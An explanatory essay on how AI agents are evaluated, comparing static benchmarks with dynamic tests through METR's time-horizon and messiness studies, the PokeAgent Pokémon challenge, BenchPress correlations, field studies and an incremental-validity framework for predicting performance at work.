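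*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, describes an experiment at METR that suggests how much familiarity with software speeds up work on it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, though this range is rough because only four of the problems have times for both groups. A maintainer finished one job, writing simple comments in ten files, in less than five minutes. A contractor took over an hour and a half, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success fairly well, but the maintainers' times did not.

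Yao's economic evidence is weaker, because flawed benchmarks may not be the reason AI has had little effect on the economy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities improve, so growth could stay flat even if every benchmark were perfect.

The criticism of independent tasks applies to most dynamic benchmarks as well as most static ones, because the agent carries no memory from one task to the next. τ-bench adds a simulated customer, but the agent starts each conversation with no memory of the last. EBR-bench is an exception because the agent can carry notes from one game to the next. An evaluator could do the same with a static benchmark by giving the agent its tasks in order and letting it keep notes.

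Some researchers think a simulated user is too small a change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* argues that tests without people cannot easily measure whether a model works well with someone who asks follow-up questions or needs to check its output. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want evaluators to measure how well people and AI perform as a team, partly because developers build what evaluators reward. They expect such tests to lead to AI that complements people instead of replacing them. This argument concerns which abilities developers should pursue, and it could be right even if team scores predicted nothing new about existing models.

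### Scores that are too high and too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Scores can be too high because anything precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work. For example, project maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Scores can be too low when an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, or because an evaluator with hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend much on each or step in when something incidental goes wrong.

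Both errors can affect the same score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 programming tasks, but maintainers would accept only 25 of its solutions. It failed another 10 tasks because a website blocked it, and would have passed them with a little help. The published score of 60 then overstates how often the agent produces usable code without supervision (25 tasks) and understates how many tasks it can pass under good conditions (70).

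Simulations such as Vending-Bench share many of these problems, so the argument supports studying agents in real settings more than it supports replacing static benchmarks with simulations.

Kapoor and colleagues also mention earlier work in which several of them found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. A leaderboard that lists only averages doesn't show this. But measuring reliability doesn't require a dynamic test either, because an evaluator can run a static benchmark several times and calculate pass^k.

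### What messier tasks do to success rates

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR directly tested the effect of messiness. They listed 16 properties that make real work harder than a typical test, including novel situations, limited resources that the agent can use up, real-time coordination, and mistakes that the agent can't undo. Two contractors and a researcher labelled METR's longer tasks for these properties, and a task's *messiness score* was the number of properties it had.

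The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In the study, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, after adjusting for task length. If two tasks take a person equally long but have messiness scores of 2 and 6, the agents' average success rate would be about 32 percentage points lower on the messier one. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. This linear estimate can't hold for much messier tasks, because the predicted success rates would soon fall below zero.

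Messiness did not visibly slow progress, however. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This affects forecasts of when models will be able to do month-long tasks. If messiness halved every model's time horizon, that date would come one doubling later, or about seven months at the pace METR measured then, whereas halving the speed of growth would double the wait.

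Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties partly because these seemed hard for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect and make it a poor guide to later models. Even the messiest task scored only 8, so the study compares clean tasks with slightly less clean ones, and the trend could be different for research papers or negotiations.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* draws a harsher conclusion from the same analysis. No model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks, and the article argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are the most realistic. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the figure reflects length as well as mess. The 30% limit can't apply to the short messy tasks in METR's updated analysis, where success rose by 40 percentage points and so must have reached at least 40%. Still,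 readers of the graph could easily miss how much lower the success rates were on the messier tasks.

Later work at METR also suggests that clean tasks overstate agents' abilities. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The kind of work matters even more. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its original tasks, while horizons for mathematics were similar. In a March note, METR (2026) added that the collection has only about 230 tasks, so the horizon estimates depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length and how messy they are. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

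The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

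Results on messy tasks help users estimate how well a model will perform, but the analysis doesn't show that messiness changes how models rank. If it lowers every model's success rate by the same 32 points, a company that wants to hand over a job needs to know that, but a company choosing between two models would still make the same choice.

### Pokémon and 49 other benchmarks

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a dynamic test ranks models differently from leaderboards. The benchmark grew out of a 2025 competition with more than 100 teams and has two tracks.

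In the *speedrunning* track, an agent plays the role-playing game Pokémon Emerald until it defeats the first major opponent, passing 15 milestones on the way. The game continues while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning lengthens the run. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash, the fastest of five general models in the organisers' harness, took about 2 hours 24 minutes. The winning team's agent took 40 minutes. The team had a language model write scripts for parts of the route, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. Leading models without a harness made almost no progress, and agents in harnesses made for programming lost track of how far they had got.

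In the *battling* track, two players with partly hidden teams move at the same time for 20 to 100 turns, each choosing from about nine options per turn. The score is the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. After a small mistake, weaker models often made more and lost games they could still have won. A test made of separate questions can't show this, because one wrong answer doesn't make the next question harder.

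Karten and colleagues compared battling with ordinary benchmarks using BenchPress, a table of 83 models' results on 49 benchmarks. The table is strong evidence that most scores rise together. Two numbers per model account for over 90% of the variation in scores, and a model's results on five benchmarks are enough to predict its results on the other 44 to within about 7 points.

Karten and colleagues had battle scores for 16 of these models. They correlated the models' battle ranking with their ranking on each benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The strongest correlation was 0.77, and the average size of the correlations was 0.45. The two numbers that explain 91% of the variation in standard scores explained only 27% of the variation in battle scores. They conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to (almost unrelated to) standard benchmarks.

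That is too strong. If battling were unrelated to the other benchmarks, correlations across 16 models would average about 0.2 in size by chance, well below 0.45. Battling seems to be moderately related to them, but with so few models, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. A single correlation of 0.45 from 16 models has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Noise could make a strong relationship look moderate. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, but half the variation in battle scores is random, as is a tenth of the variation in the benchmark. The expected correlation is then

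0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54.

In that case, the 27% would also be more than half of the explainable variation. Real battle scores may be much less noisy, because the organisers could run many games, but the example shows why the reliability of both tests matters.

The harness could also have changed the order of the models. Karten and colleagues gave every language model a harness that described the game in text and could search several moves ahead. The harness let even small models play reasonably well, so it may have hidden differences in the models' own ability to plan. It would be fairer to leave one standard benchmark out of BenchPress, predict its scores from the others for the same 16 models, and check whether that prediction is much better than the one for Pokémon.

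Standard benchmarks may agree with one another only because newer models are usually better at almost everything. Any two improving abilities will correlate across several years of models, even if they are unrelated among the models released in any one year. Someone choosing a model today is comparing only current ones. Two of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, scored about the same on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored far higher on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

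### Which tests to build next

One response is to keep static benchmarks and make better ones. They are cheap to run and repeatable, and they let researchers who have never met test their methods under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who called benchmarking the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success over the past 50 years. If five benchmarks do predict 44 others, a few carefully written ones may be enough to rank models for most purposes.

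But BenchPress can show only how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. If none of the 49 benchmarks tests an ability, their scores could predict one another perfectly without measuring it. The predictions could also fail for future models if developers trained specifically for the five chosen tests.

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, accept these strengths of static benchmarks but want separate principles for interactive ones. They describe any evaluation as a function

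*E*: *X* → *Y*,

where *X* is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, *Y* is the set of possible judgements, and *E* is the procedure that turns one into the other. For an exam question, the evidence is the answer. In an interactive test it is the *trajectory*, the whole record of what the agent did, what it saw and how the situation changed.

One paper counts a test as interactive only if the agent's earlier actions affect what happens next and this matters to the evaluation, which excludes scripted conversations of any length. Among the existing tests it mapped, most still judged only whether the agent had reached its goal, and few measured whether it could recover from mistakes. If a test checks only the final booking, an agent that fixes a customer's flight at the first attempt might get the same score as one that cancels the wrong flight and has to buy it back.

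This is a good reason to score more than the final result, although the final result can also depend on recovery, as it does in Vending-Bench. To score the process, people or models must often judge whether a step was sensible, and they may mark down an unusual method that works. A more detailed score does not necessarily predict anything better, so it needs the same evidence as any other score.

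Kapoor and colleagues want more studies in real settings, such as their CRUX project, because they think benchmarks can't establish the *upper bound* of what agents can do, meaning an agent's best performance with plenty of money and help with incidental obstacles. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, so running one model once on a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million. Models are also saturating existing tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview did so on many of the company's most objective evaluations. A model's best performance today may soon be common, so studies that find it early give people time to prepare.

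However, a successful field study shows that an agent can do at least what it did in the study. A better harness or a larger budget might let it do more, so neither success nor failure establishes an upper limit on its abilities. Field studies are therefore well suited to discovering new abilities, but a regulator who wants assurance that a model can't do something dangerous also needs other evidence.

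Field studies can be more standardised than those that use a single shop or app. Epoch AI welcomed CRUX and cited the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which included official grading of AI solutions, as an early example of this kind of evaluation. The problems were new and the marking scheme was the same for everyone, so there was much less doubt about comparing results. But few kinds of work have an annual contest with expert markers.

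### Predicting performance at work

The direct way to show that a dynamic score adds information is to predict how well models do at real work, first from static scores alone and then from both kinds of score. If the second prediction is better for models that the researchers did not use to make the formula, the dynamic score has added something. Psychologists call this *incremental validity*, and the simplest version uses the formula

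*W* = *a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *D* + error,

where *W* is performance at work, *S* is the static score and *D* is the dynamic score. If *c* is zero, the dynamic score is no help once the static score is known.

In all four of the table's invented cases, the static score has a correlation of 0.8 with performance at work, so it explains 64% of the variation by itself.

| Dynamic score's correlation with the static score | Dynamic score's correlation with work | Variation explained by both scores |
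|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 64% |

A dynamic test can look very realistic and add almost nothing to the prediction, as in the top row. A test with a correlation of only 0.5 with work can add as much as one with 0.8 if it measures something different from the static test. But a different test can also add nothing, as in the bottom row, where the dynamic score is only weakly related to the static one. Karten and colleagues believe Pokémon battling is also weakly related to static tests, and the unrelated part of its score might reflect knowledge of Pokémon.

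Such a study would need about 40 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 64% to 71%. Models from one company resemble one another, so the real number would be higher. Researchers would also need a good measure of performance at work, which is the hardest part. They could use payment, but METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, which METR could not explain.

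The experiment with METR's own software is a small step in this direction. Kwa and colleagues used their benchmark results to predict success on real problems, and the predictions were reasonable when based on the contractors' times. But the researchers did not test whether a dynamic score would have improved the predictions, and the few problems all came from one organisation.

A company that already uses several models could do a larger study without inventing any tasks. It could assign ordinary requests to models at random, give every model the same tools, and ask the people who made the requests whether they could use the result. Without random assignment, staff would give the hardest requests to the model they trusted most, which would make that model look worse than it is.
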